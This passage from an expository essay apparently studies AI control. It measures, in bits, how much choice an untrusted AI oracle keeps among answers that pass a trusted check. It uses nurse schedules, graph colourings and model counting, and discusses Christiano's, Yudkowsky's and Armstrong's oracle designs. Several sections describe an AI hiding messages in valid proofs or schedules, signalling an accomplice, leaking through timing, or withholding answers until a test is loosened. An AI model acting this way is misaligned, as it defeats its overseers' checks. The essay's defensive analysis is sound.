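# Measuring how much choice an untrusted AI has among valid answers, in bits

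## Why a correct answer can still serve the answerer's purposes

An AI oracle is an AI that can affect the outside world only by answering questions. AI safety researchers have long discussed oracles as a way to get useful work out of an AI whose goals nobody can vouch for. Some of that work concerns questions whose answers a simple, trusted program can check, so that only correct answers get through. But many questions have more than one correct answer, and the AI can still choose which one to give. Counting bits measures how much choice remains.

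The AI in this setting is an *answerer*. It is untrusted, meaning that the people asking it questions have no good evidence about what it is trying to bring about, so they plan for the case in which it has purposes of its own. An untrusted answerer need not be hostile. The people asking choose beforehand a program to check its answers, called the *acceptance test*, and no answer reaches anyone unless it passes.

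The check is still needed when the AI is locked up. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an AI in a perfect box, with one output channel and no leaks, can still affect the world because people read its answers and act on them. Nobody knows how good a future AI might be at exploiting this, so Armstrong and O'Rourke make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible output would eventually lead to the AI's release, and that the AI can find it.

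### A question with eight correct answers

Suppose a clinic has four night shifts to fill, Monday to Thursday, and four nurses, Asha, Ben, Chen and Dora, who will take one night each. Asha can work only Monday or Tuesday, and Ben only Wednesday or Thursday. Chen and Dora can work any night. The clinic asks an AI for a schedule and checks the answer with a ten-line program.

Four people can fill four nights in 24 ways, and eight of those pass. Asha gets one of two nights, Ben gets one of two nights, and Chen and Dora can take the remaining two in either order, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A *bit* is the amount of choice between two equal options, so whoever settles the schedule has three bits of choice.

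Now suppose the answerer wants Dora on duty on Wednesday, perhaps because she never looks at the server logs. Two of the eight passing schedules put her there, and the checking program is right to accept either one. Or the answerer may not care who works when, and may use the schedule as a signal. With eight passing schedules, it can send any one of eight prearranged messages to someone who will see the schedule. Neither use requires a false statement. The check still limits the answerer, because it rejects 16 of the 24 arrangements, including every one with Ben on Monday.

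The clinic's question is one of many whose answers can be checked quickly with a *certificate*, a string that lets a checker confirm that an answer is right. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a certificate whose length and checking time stay below some fixed power of the question's length. "Is there a schedule that meets these conditions?" is in NP, and any valid schedule is a certificate for it. "Does this theorem have a formal proof of at most a million symbols?" is also in NP if the limit counts as part of the question's length, and any such proof is a certificate.

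Such questions suit an untrusted answerer because checking an answer can take far less computation than finding one. A checker can work through a formal proof of *n* binary symbols in roughly *n* steps, whereas a blind search has 2ⁿ strings of that length to try, which is more than 10³⁰ at *n* = 100. The people asking can leave the search to the answerer and check the result instead of trusting it. But the definition of NP requires only that each true "yes" have at least one certificate, and sets no upper limit on the number.

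### From hand-picked proofs to one-bit filters

Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, described the problem through a story about a genie in a bottle. The genie is far more intelligent than any human and wants to destroy civilisation. The bottle's owner controls a filter that everything the genie says must pass through. The owner can ask for anything a machine can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a physical theory that explains puzzling data.

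Christiano argued that harmful messages could get past a filter that blocks everything except solutions. A valid proof could still contain "an encoding of some terrible threat", and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. A proof has room for a hidden message because its writer chooses the method, the order of the lemmas, the names of the variables and any needless detours, and a checker accepts all of these as long as each step follows.

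In 2010 the example was hypothetical. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. The proof runs to 17 million lines. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, there is no human-readable paper because written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

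There is no evidence in the certification of hidden content in this proof, but none of the four checks tests for it. The proof is so long that even rare choices of wording could leave room for a message. If one in every thousand of its roughly 17 million lines allowed two equally valid wordings, those choices could carry 17,000 bits, enough for about 2,000 characters of ordinary text.

Christiano's remedy was a filter that hides the solution from the owner and reports only whether the genie found one, so the owner sees a single bit. The timing of the reply could also carry information, so the filter accepts messages for, say, ten minutes and always reports at the end of that period. The genie cannot fake a success, because the filter reports one only after checking a real solution. It can still withhold a solution it has. Christiano hoped to prevent this by making the genie's release or destruction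 depend on the result, assuming that the genie cares about its own release above everything else.

Some commenters doubted that any filter could withstand an opponent much cleverer than its builders. Christiano replied that checking a formal proof is a simple mechanical job, unlike finding one, and that reliable checkers already existed. The 2026 verification supports this for mathematics, since several checkers written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share an exploitable bug. One commenter pointed out that a new theory of physics is a harder case, because if testing it requires experiments, the filter is no longer a small program that someone can verify.

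A bare "yes" is also much less useful than a proof. Christiano planned to recover a complete proof by putting many yes-or-no questions to a series of genies, so that the owner would get a solution no genie had "hand-picked". The plan failed, and Christiano later added a note saying that it does not work at all. The note credited commenters, several of whom had argued that separate genies might coordinate their answers. The aim is still relevant, and one of the commenters described the danger as correct information whose "degrees of freedom besides correctness" have all been turned against the reader.

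Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, reaches a similar filter through a dialogue. Alice keeps adding restrictions to a question-answering AI: a sealed chamber on the Moon, layers of simulation, an answer of a few bits at a fixed time. Bob keeps finding flaws. He relents only when the AI may only submit proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A verifier checks the proof and outputs a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. People receive one bit per theorem and never see the proof itself.

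Bob then complains that the device is useless, or close to it. In Bob's field, the mathematics of safe AI, most of the work lies in thinking up the right theorems, and Bob reckons that such a box would have put the field ahead by a week or a month. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well. Bob objects because a proposal can convey a lot of information, which gives the AI many ways to influence how people build later systems. A cleverer box would not remove this trade-off, because the reader can learn more only if the box outputs more information.

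Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a compromise between a single bit and free text. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* must pick its answer from a list that contains nothing likely to lead to the AI's escape. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". Where people cannot vet every entry, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. A question with 1,024 possible answers takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust no message longer than 5 bits. The 5-bit limit is only an illustration, and they offer no method for finding the real one. It is also unclear how short a "short" list should be. In *Contest* (2019), a call for good questions to put to an oracle, Armstrong suggested asking one which of a million research projects to fund, which would give it about 20 bits of choice if it could pick freely.

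The design also assumes that the AI cares only about its reward for the present answer. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the work, asked, "Aren't you just assuming that the AI will play nice?" Armstrong answered that the designers define the reward, so they can in theory make it end with the episode. That is still a strong assumption to make about an untrusted system. Limiting the number of options doesn't require it, at least for a single answer. The clinic's answerer has three bits of choice among valid schedules, whatever its motives.

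A list limits what the answerer can say, whether right or wrong. A test that accepts only correct answers can leave far less choice than the length of the message suggests. If we ask for the prime factors of a 600-digit number, in ascending order and decimal notation, exactly one reply is correct. The answerer may send hundreds of digits, but it chooses only whether to reply. The clinic's schedule, by contrast, fits on one line but leaves the answerer three bits of choice.

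### Asking for exactly one right answer

If the problem is that a question can have several correct answers, one response is to ask only questions that have a single correct answer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose this in their plan for a "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate probabilities and pursue no goals. They want a training objective with a single solution, so that each query has one valid probability. They argue that several equally correct answers would give a hidden agent inside the system "degrees of freedom" to influence the world.

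The worked example is narrow. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. When B is impossible, both numbers are zero, so the ratio is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. The proposed fix is to reject questions whose premises are contradictory or so improbable that numerical errors could dominate the result.

Announcing a prediction can change the event it is about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may choose words that make its answer come true. Heitzig (2026) gives a numerical example in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. A founder asks an oracle how likely a startup is to succeed, and the investors will read the reply. If the oracle announces 0.1, the startup gets little money or effort, and 0.1 turns out to be right.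 If it announces 0.9, that also turns out to be right, as does 0.8, though precariously. All three answers are accurate, so by choosing one the oracle determines how likely the startup is to succeed.

Bengio and colleagues recognized this problem in 2025 and proposed asking what would happen if the AI's output had no effect on the world. They also recognized that if this hypothetical contradicts what the AI has learned from its data, the premise is impossible and any answer is again valid. In a later version of the plan, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the AI predicts what would follow from each possible announcement, which gives it one well-defined target. If several announcements would each come true, code outside the AI picks one using explicit criteria that people can audit.

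Heitzig would remove the oracle's choice altogether by having it report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. The drawback appears in Heitzig's own worked version of the startup story, where the smallest set that satisfies the rule includes 0.1 and leaves out both hopeful values. A variant that treats all three values alike gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90, which doesn't mislead the founder but provides very little information.

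For certificates, the natural counterpart is to demand one particular solution, such as the alphabetically first schedule or the shortest proof. The clinic has only 24 possible arrangements, so it can try them all and confirm that it received the right one. When a commenter suggested that the genie supply a solution together with a proof that no shorter one exists, Christiano answered that a hundred smart people with a hundred years might well prove the Riemann hypothesis but would hardly be able to show that their proof was the shortest. If the acceptance test can't check that a proof is the shortest, the answerer can still choose among all the valid proofs.

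Many useful questions will therefore still leave some choice among correct answers, and the practical questions are how much choice remains and whether anyone can measure it. The clinic's case is easy to calculate, because eight schedules pass and the base-2 logarithm of eight is three, which makes three bits of choice. For a long proof, a computer program or a drug design, nobody can list all the answers that would pass, and it is not obvious when two of them should count as different.

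## Defining the set of acceptable answers and taking its logarithm

The clinic's three bits come from counting the schedules that pass. Any question with an acceptance test has such a count, even when nobody can work it out. The *acceptable set*, *S*, contains every answer that would pass the test for a given question. *N* is the number of answers in S, and the *bits of selection*, *k*, are its base-2 logarithm:

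k = log₂ N

If there is only one acceptable answer, k = 0, and each doubling of the number of acceptable answers, N, adds one bit. k need not be a whole number, since three acceptable answers give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An AI that can also stay silent has N + 1 options.

N includes acceptable answers that the answerer might never find. One step of Christiano's plan in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* relied on the genie being able to think of only one passing message. Nobody can measure what an unfamiliar AI can think of, but the number of acceptable answers that exist doesn't depend on the AI. If the answerer can find only some of them, k overstates its choice, which is safer than understating it.

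A bit of selection is also different from a bit of the answer's text. The two were confused in a discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), a post about getting useful work out of an untrusted AI. One commenter imagined an AI that writes a plan for curing cancer and has exactly one bit of hidden influence over it. The AI uses that bit to pick the database with the weaker default security, which makes its own escape much more likely. Another commenter replied that having two acceptable answers does not let an AI change any bit of the plan it likes. It can only choose between two complete plans, and the test determines which two. An AI that could change any one of 1,000 yes-or-no details, or none, would have 1,001 options, or almost ten bits. One bit would be enough to choose the less secure database only if the two acceptable plans happened to differ in their database.

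### What the count limits

Suppose the answerer can affect some result, such as who works on Wednesday or how much money a company makes next year, only through its answer, A. With everything else held fixed, each answer leads to one result, so N possible answers can lead to at most N results. If chance also plays a part, each answer sets the odds of the possible results, so the answerer can choose among at most N sets of odds.

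This argument holds however intelligent the AI is. A very clever AI may foresee where each of the eight schedules would lead when the clinic cannot, but it can still choose among only eight outcomes. Often there are fewer, because different answers can lead to the same outcome. If all that matters is whether Dora works on Wednesday, the eight schedules have only two outcomes.

The count also limits what an answer can reveal. Let Z be any secret that the answerer knows and its readers don't, such as a password or a message for an accomplice. The *Shannon entropy* of the answer, H(A), is the average uncertainty, in bits, about what the answer will be. It is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the answer that turns up. The *mutual information*, I(Z;A), is the amount by which seeing the answer reduces uncertainty about the secret, again on average. The limit is

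I(Z;A) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ N

The left-hand inequality holds because mutual information is symmetric. Seeing the answer removes as much uncertainty about the secret as learning the secret would remove about the answer. That amount cannot exceed H(A), the initial uncertainty about the answer.

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (Phan, 2015) proves the right-hand inequality with Lagrange multipliers, a method from calculus for finding a maximum under a constraint. The constraint here is that the probabilities add up to 1, and entropy is highest when they all equal 1/N, which gives log₂ N. A shorter proof uses the fact that the graph of the logarithm gets flatter as it rises, so the average of the logarithms of several numbers never exceeds the logarithm of the numbers' average. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), so it is at most the logarithm of the average of 1/p. That average is the sum of p ×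 1/p over all the answers that can occur, which equals the number of those answers and is therefore at most N.

An answerer can reach this limit, for example by using the clinic's eight schedules as eight equally likely prearranged messages.

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when there is a small chance of a complete leak. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, therefore looks at the chance that an observer guesses the secret in one try. The count N also limits how much this chance can rise. An observer has one best guess for each possible answer, so at most N guesses. Before the answer is seen, none of these is more likely to be right than the best blind guess. Seeing the answer can therefore multiply the chance of success by at most N. In one of Smith's examples, voters choose between two candidates at random and officials publish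 the tally. With six voters, there are 64 possible sets of votes and seven possible tallies, and the tally raises the chance of guessing how everyone voted from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64.

Phan and Smith work on *quantitative information flow*, the study of how much a program's output reveals about its secret inputs. If a program doesn't use randomness, its output can reveal at most the logarithm of the number of distinct outputs possible with the public input held fixed. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) illustrates this with a program that reads one public number and one secret number. If the public number is a multiple of four, the program returns the remainder when the secret number is divided by four. Otherwise, it returns the remainder when the public number is divided by four. A public input of 8 allows four outputs, or two bits, while a public input of 9 allows one output, which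 reveals nothing. Averaged over random inputs, the leak is half a bit.

When people consult an untrusted AI, their question corresponds to the public input and the AI's internal workings to the secret. So k is a property of the question and its test. The same AI might have no choice on one question and thousands of bits of choice on another.

Clarkson and Schneider apply the same mathematics to integrity. They measure *contamination*, the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, and show that it mirrors the leakage of secrets. A single count of acceptable answers can therefore limit both how much an answerer influences outcomes and how much information it leaks.

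### Three ways to get the limit wrong

The test must reject every answer outside the counted set. Suppose the clinic's program reads the first four names it receives and ignores the rest of the message. The clinic believes that k = 3, but the answerer can add a letter of any length after the fourth name, and it will arrive with the schedule. The limit depends on the number of answers the program actually accepts, including any that its designers never meant to allow. A test that rejects some good answers makes the answerer less useful, but the limit still holds.

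People also have to settle the question and the test before the AI can affect either. If the AI can pick one of 16 questions, each with a single right answer, it has four bits of choice, even though it has none once the question is set. The same problem arises when people loosen a test after a failure. *How to safely use an optimizer* proposes adding a condition that makes dangerous answers very unlikely to pass, and warns against relaxing it if no answer comes back. The AI might be withholding a harmless answer until people relax the test enough to let a dangerous one through.

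Finally, nothing except the answer may get out. Blackwell and colleagues do not count running time, memory use or power consumption, but they show how much running time alone can reveal. Their example program compares a guessed password with the real one, letter by letter, and stops at the first mismatch. It outputs only "true" or "false", but it runs a little longer for each correct letter, so an attacker who times it can work out the letters one at a time. A nine-letter password then takes at most 9 × 26 = 234 guesses, instead of up to 26⁹ (more than five trillion). The program has two possible outputs whether or not the attacker can time it. Christiano's fixed reporting time guards against this kind of leak.

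### From a raw answer to a number

People have to write the test first, because it determines which answers are in S. They then limit the length of an answer, because anyone can keep lengthening a valid proof by adding unused lemmas. Without a limit, N and k are infinite. *How to safely use an optimizer* likewise assumes a finite set of possible outputs, such as all strings up to some maximum length.

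A length limit gives a crude upper bound on k. There are 64¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 characters over an alphabet of 64 symbols. Each symbol carries six bits, since 2⁶ = 64, so a proof of that length leaves at most 60,000 bits. Allowing shorter proofs adds only about 0.02 of a bit. The true figure is lower because most strings are not proofs, but finding it would require counting the valid ones. A limit of 60,000 bits is not very reassuring, since that is enough for about 7,500 characters of ordinary text.

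If the filter turns each accepted answer into some output, N should be the number of different outputs. With a one-bit filter like Christiano's, for example, every acceptable proof produces the same report, so the AI's choice among them doesn't affect what the reader sees.

#### Merging answers that differ only in form

Acceptable answers often differ in ways that don't matter to the user, such as the spacing of a computer program or the order of independent steps in a proof. People can *merge* such answers by sorting S into groups of equivalent answers and counting the groups.

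The smaller count is valid only if a trusted program replaces each answer with a standard version before anyone sees it. If the answer is code, the program might rename the variables v1, v2, v3 and so on, in order of appearance, and then standardize the spacing. Every answer in a group must have the same standard version.

The answerer cannot be trusted to do the merging itself. If the user asks it to send a standard version but doesn't check that it did, it can depart from the standard, and an accomplice can read each departure as a signal. The user's promise to ignore the differences is not enough either, because other people may see the answer, and a computer that processes it may behave differently depending on details that a human reader would skip.

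The trusted program can also reject any answer that isn't already in standard form, which makes the form part of the acceptance test. In the discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer*, a commenter gave two examples of such rules for AI-written code. The code might have to declare each variable at the latest valid point and use only three of the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the numbers it is working on. A simple checker could enforce both rules. The post's author asked whether the idea was to require a standard form that would leave a possibly malicious programmer fewer choices.

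Merging equivalent answers is useful even when it is incomplete. No program can decide in every case whether two pieces of software do the same thing, so some equivalent answers will remain separate, which makes the count larger than necessary but still valid. Merging answers that are not equivalent is a more direct problem, because the user may receive something other than the answer that passed the acceptance test. The filter can guard against this by running the test again on the standard version.

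#### Keeping only the parts that matter

Sometimes the user needs only part of an answer. Suppose a ward manager at the clinic wants to know only who will work on Thursday night. The eight schedules put Ben, Chen or Dora on duty then, so if the manager receives only that name, the answerer has 1.58 bits of choice instead of 3. *Projection* means keeping only the parts of an answer that matter to the user and counting answers that agree in those parts as one.

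The term *projection* comes from *model counting*, the problem of counting the ways to make a logical formula true. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2024) explains that formulas often contain auxiliary variables, which help to express the conditions but shouldn't add to the count. Projection counts only the distinct settings of the variables of interest. One of the paper's examples is the formula "(a or b) and (c or d)". Each half is true for three of the four settings of its two variables, so the formula has nine solutions, or 3.17 bits. Projecting onto a and d leaves four combinations, or two bits. Projection never increases the count, because each full solution has only one projected version.

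The count depends on who reads the answer. If the clinic pins the full schedule to the wall, the manager's decisions about Thursday still depend on only three possibilities, but an accomplice who walks past can receive all three bits. Anyone concerned about hidden messages therefore has to project onto everything that anyone can see, though projecting onto what the manager uses is enough if only the manager's actions matter.

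### A ring of ten points

Ten radio masts stand around a lake, and each must use one of three frequencies. Neighbouring masts interfere if they share a frequency. Assigning frequencies without interference is equivalent to colouring a ring of ten points with three colours so that neighbours always differ.

Ten points in a line have 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536 valid colourings, because the first point can have any of three colours and each of the other nine can have either of the two colours not used on the point before it. When the ends are joined to form a ring, only the colourings whose ends differ remain valid. Those whose ends match correspond one-to-one with the valid colourings of a ring of nine, because the two matching ends can be fused into one point. The number for a ring of ten is therefore 1,536 minus the number for a ring of nine. A ring of three has six valid colourings, and repeating the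 subtraction for each larger ring gives 18, 30, 66, 126, 258, 510 and finally 1,026 for a ring of ten. For any even number of points n, the total is 2ⁿ + 2.

So N = 1,026 and k is almost exactly 10 bits. Without the rule about neighbours, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 colourings, or 15.85 bits.

If the three frequencies are interchangeable, the names of the colours don't matter. Three names can be shuffled in six ways, so each valid colouring belongs to a group of six that differ only in the names. This is true even of the colourings that alternate between two colours, because there are six ways to choose an ordered pair from three. Counting each group as one answer leaves 1,026 / 6 = 171 patterns, or 7.4 bits. A trusted program can merge each group by going round the ring from mast 1 and renaming the colours in order of first appearance. The answerer then chooses only which masts share a frequency,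 and the program decides which frequency each set of masts gets.

Merging the names removes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of choice, however long the ring is. The remaining choice grows by about one bit for each extra point, so a ring of 1,000 points still leaves the answerer nearly 1,000 bits. In a large problem, removing a few superficial differences has little effect if each part of the answer still allows a choice.

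### Optimization power

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an earlier measure, in bits, of how strongly a process steers the world towards the outcomes it prefers. The measure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the optimization power is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

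We can treat an acceptance test as a preference in which all passing answers are equally good and all failing answers are equally bad. Suppose an answer is a string of n binary digits, and 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible strings pass. Producing a passing answer then takes −log₂(2ᵏ/2ⁿ) = n − k bits of optimization. Those n − k bits serve the people asking, and the answerer can use the remaining k bits for its own purposes.

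By Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, k also limits how far the answerer can steer the result toward its own preferences. Suppose it ranks the acceptable answers by those preferences and picks its favourite. The fraction of the N answers that are at least as good as its pick is at least 1/N, because the pick itself counts, so its optimization power within S is at most −log₂(1/N), which is k. If the answerer cares only that Dora is on duty on Wednesday, as she is in two of the clinic's eight schedules, it uses two of its three bits.

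Calculating optimization power requires knowing what the process prefers, which Yudkowsky acknowledged can be hard to tell. For example, a random-looking string of 30 coin flips could be exactly the string some mind wanted. The bits of selection avoid this problem because they set a limit before the answerer replies, and that limit applies to every preference the answerer could have.

The value of k also depends less than n − k on how people describe the problem. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure seemed to depend mainly on the size of the problem space, and the same is true of n − k. If the clinic switches from a short code to a long form for its schedules, far more strings are possible and nearly all of them fail, so n − k increases. But k stays at three as long as each schedule can be written in only one valid way.

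Other objections are about effort. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and another that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization. Yudkowsky replied to a similar objection that the measure describes how small a target a process hits, and that difficulty depends on how a particular mind searches. Leaving effort out helps when limiting an untrusted AI's choice, because nobody knows what such an AI finds easy.

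Yudkowsky's measure compares outcomes against a default, which requires estimating how likely each outcome would be without any optimization. The commenter with the two buttons called finding that default "the entire problem". Counting avoids this problem by giving every acceptable answer the same weight.

Equal weights can mislead, however. In *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, Lacombe and Bardin (2025) examine the same logarithm as a measure of how much control an attacker has over a value in a faulty program, and object that it treats all values as equally dangerous. In their example, two bugs each let an attacker choose among 40 possible sizes for data the program copies into memory, or 5.3 bits. With one bug, every available size is close to 2⁶⁴ bytes, and the program crashes. With the other, the attacker can overwrite up to 40 bytes of memory and may be able to take control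 of the program. Lacombe and Bardin suggest weighting each possible value by the threat it poses and adding up the weights, which requires someone to judge how dangerous each value is.

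## Counting acceptable answers exactly, and why this is hard

The clinic's eight schedules and the ring's 1,026 colourings were easy to count by hand. Most questions are harder, and the usual tool is a *model counter*, a program that counts the solutions of a logical formula. To use one, people must first write their acceptance test as a formula whose solutions are the acceptable answers.

### Turning a test into a formula

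Most counters read a formula in which every variable is either true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a *clause* is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true. The formula is a list of clauses, and a *solution* is a setting of all the variables that satisfies every clause.

The clinic's question needs 16 variables, one for each pairing of a nurse with a night, such as "Asha works Monday". Four clauses, one per night, require that somebody works. There are four nurses and six pairs of nights, so another 24 clauses stop any nurse from working two nights. Four more rule out the nights when Asha and Ben are unavailable. No clause has to forbid two nurses on the same night, because four nurses working at most one night each can cover four nights only if each works a different night. Of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to set the variables to true or false, exactly eight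 satisfy all 32 clauses.

The same approach works for any test program if answers have a maximum length and the program always stops within a fixed number of steps. A computer runs the program as a series of elementary operations on bits, and the translation gives the result of each operation its own variable. If z is the variable for "x and y", the clauses "x or not z", "y or not z", and "z or not x or not y" ensure that it has the right value. A last clause requires the program's final output to be "accept". Once the bits of the answer are set, the clauses determine the value of every other variable. Each acceptable answer therefore corresponds to exactly one solution, and the formula has N solutions.

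If the translation leaves one of the extra variables free, every answer counts twice and k comes out one bit too high. This overestimate is safe, and projecting onto the bits of the answer corrects it. A formula that describes a stricter test than the one in use is worse, because it makes k too low. For the clinic's careless program, a formula about four names has eight solutions, but a formula translated from the program would also count everything the answerer could write after the fourth name.

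### Splitting, multiplying and storing

Trying every setting works for 16 variables but not for 300, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings. *gDMC* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that exact counters generally use instead. The counter picks a variable, counts the solutions where that variable is true and those where it is false, and adds the two counts. When the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, it counts each group's solutions separately and multiplies the results. It also stores the count for each subproblem in case that subproblem comes up again.

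In the earlier formula "(a or b) and (c or d)", the two clauses share no variables, so the counter handles them separately. It splits the first clause on a. If a is true, b can be true or false, which gives two solutions. If a is false, b has to be true, which gives one. The first clause therefore has 2 + 1 = 3 solutions. The second also has three, so the counter multiplies 3 × 3 to get the same nine solutions as before, without listing them. With 100 such clauses, it would do about 100 small additions and multiplications to count 3¹⁰⁰ solutions, or 158.5 bits.

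Storing results helps most when the parts are connected. Suppose a counter works round the ring of ten masts and has assigned frequencies to masts 1 to 5. There are 48 valid ways to do that, but the number of ways to finish the ring depends only on masts 1 and 5, which border the unassigned masts. Those two masts have nine combinations of frequencies, so the counter solves nine subproblems instead of 48. On a ring of 1,000 masts, it stores at most nine numbers per mast, or 9,000 in all, to count about 10³⁰¹ colourings.

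A projected count adds one for each setting of the chosen variables that can be completed, however many ways there are to complete it. To count only the settings of a and d in the small formula, the counter can split on those two variables first and then check, for each of the four combinations, whether any values of b and c complete it. Making b and c both true always works, because it satisfies both clauses, so the projected count is again 4.

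Modern counters also use a shortcut that can cause errors. When a counter reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and records a new clause that rules them out. The new clause follows from the whole formula, but not always from the part the counter is working on. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a part consisting of the single clause "x₄ or x₅" has three solutions, but a recorded clause forces x₄ to be true, so the counter finds only two. They prove that this can happen only if another part of the same branch has no solutions. The branch then contributes zero, so the error is harmless there, but the counter may store the wrong number and reuse it elsewhere.

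In this example the error makes the count too small, which is dangerous for anyone relying on k as an upper limit. *Model Counting* (Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, 2026), the report of a February research meeting, describes bugs in counters as still quite prevalent. Some counters now produce a certificate that a separate program can check, and *count-catcher* (2026) turns such certificates into Lean theorems.

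### Why counting can be harder than finding

*#P*, pronounced "sharp P", is the class of problems where the task is to count the certificates of a checkable question. Finding N belongs to this class whenever the answers are not too long and the acceptance test runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is below some fixed power of the problem's length.

Counting the solutions of a formula, known as *#SAT*, is *#P-complete*. This means that it is in #P and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in #P. The method would carry over because the translation described above turns any fast test into a formula with the same number of solutions. A fast method for #SAT would also show whether a formula has any solutions, which would be enough to answer every question in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

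Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Arora and Barak's textbook chapter *Complexity of counting* opens with Leslie Valiant's observation that, for many combinatorial problems, it is easy to detect whether a solution exists, but nobody knows an efficient way to count the solutions.

The clinic's question is a problem of this kind. We can write the nurses' availability as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each nurse and a column for each night. Asha's row is 1 1 0 0, Ben's is 0 0 1 1, and Chen and Dora each have 1 1 1 1. Every possible schedule uses one entry from each row and each column. The product of those entries is 1 if every nurse is available on their assigned night and 0 otherwise. The sum of these products over all schedules is the table's *permanent*, which here is 8.

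Fast algorithms can find a valid schedule of this type for thousands of nurses, or show that none exists. But Valiant (1979) proved in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* that computing the permanent of a table of zeros and ones is #P-complete. A large hospital could therefore check an AI's schedule quickly, and even find a valid one itself, yet have no practical way to count the other valid ones.

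Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems*, showed the same for many other natural problems, including counting the solutions of formulas with two literals per clause. Finding one solution to such a formula is easy, because "x or y" means that if either is false, the other must be true. A program can guess a value for one variable and follow the forced consequences. If it meets no contradiction, it can keep all those values for good and move on to an unset variable. If it meets a contradiction, it tries the opposite value, and if that also fails, the formula has no solution.

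For example, suppose an AI may choose any group of staff for a project, as long as the group doesn't include two people who have quarrelled. Each quarrel between two people x and y gives a clause with two literals, "not x or not y". Finding an acceptable group is easy, because any single person is one, but counting all the acceptable groups is #P-complete.

Valiant's proofs use a counting procedure several times and do arithmetic on the results. A simpler translation that turned every formula into a two-literal formula with the same number of solutions would make it easy to tell whether the original had any. Fichte and Hecher expect two-literal counting to rank slightly lower under stricter comparisons that don't allow this arithmetic. But a fast exact method for two-literal counting would still give a fast method for every problem in #P.

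Toda proved in 1991 that a computer with a fast #P counter could answer every question in the *polynomial hierarchy* in polynomial time. NP questions are about whether something exists. The hierarchy also includes harder questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as "Is there a smaller circuit that gives the same output as this one for every input?" It contains all questions with a fixed number of such alternations and a fast final check. *A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem* (Fortnow, 2009) gives a shorter proof of Toda's result.

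Counting the acceptable answers exactly can take far more computation than finding one, which is a problem for people who consult an untrusted AI to avoid searching for an answer themselves.

#### Projection makes it harder still

In ordinary counting, a computer can quickly check whether a given setting of the variables belongs in the count. In projected counting, a setting of the chosen variables belongs if some values of the other variables complete it, and finding those values may be hard. Fichte and Hecher list projected counting as complete for #·NP, the class of counting problems in which checking whether an object belongs in the count is an NP question.

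*Exploiting Treewidth for Projected Model Counting and its Limits* (2018) shows how slow projected counting can be. *Treewidth*, w, measures how far the connections between a formula's variables are from forming a tree. It is 1 if they form a tree and 2 if they form a ring. Ordinary counting takes time that grows roughly as 2ʷ, which is 32 when w = 5. The paper's algorithm for projected counting has a worst-case time bound that grows as 2 to the power 2ʷ⁺⁴, which is 2⁵¹² when w = 5. The paper also shows that no algorithm can avoid double-exponential growth in w if the *exponential time hypothesis* is true. This hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how long it must take to search for a formula's solutions in the worst case.

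Counting is much easier when projecting onto only a few variables. According to the documentation for *GANAK*, an exact counter, projecting onto seven variables leaves at most 2⁷ = 128 solutions, even if the formula has thousands of variables. In its example, one of the four combinations of two variables is forbidden and the other five variables are free, so the count is 3 × 2⁵ = 96, or 6.58 bits. Running a *SAT solver*, which looks for a single solution, once for each of the 128 settings would give the same count. Keeping only seven bits of an answer makes the problem harder in theory, but this simple method solves it as long as each search is manageable.

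### Why having one answer doesn't help

Once the answerer has replied, people have one acceptable answer, but in general this does not help them count the others.

To see why, take any formula F with variables x₁ to xₙ, and write #F for its number of solutions. Add a switch variable s and t padding variables, y₁ to yₜ. Then build a new formula, G, as follows:

- Replace each clause C of F with "s or C".
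- For each x variable, add the clause "not s or x".
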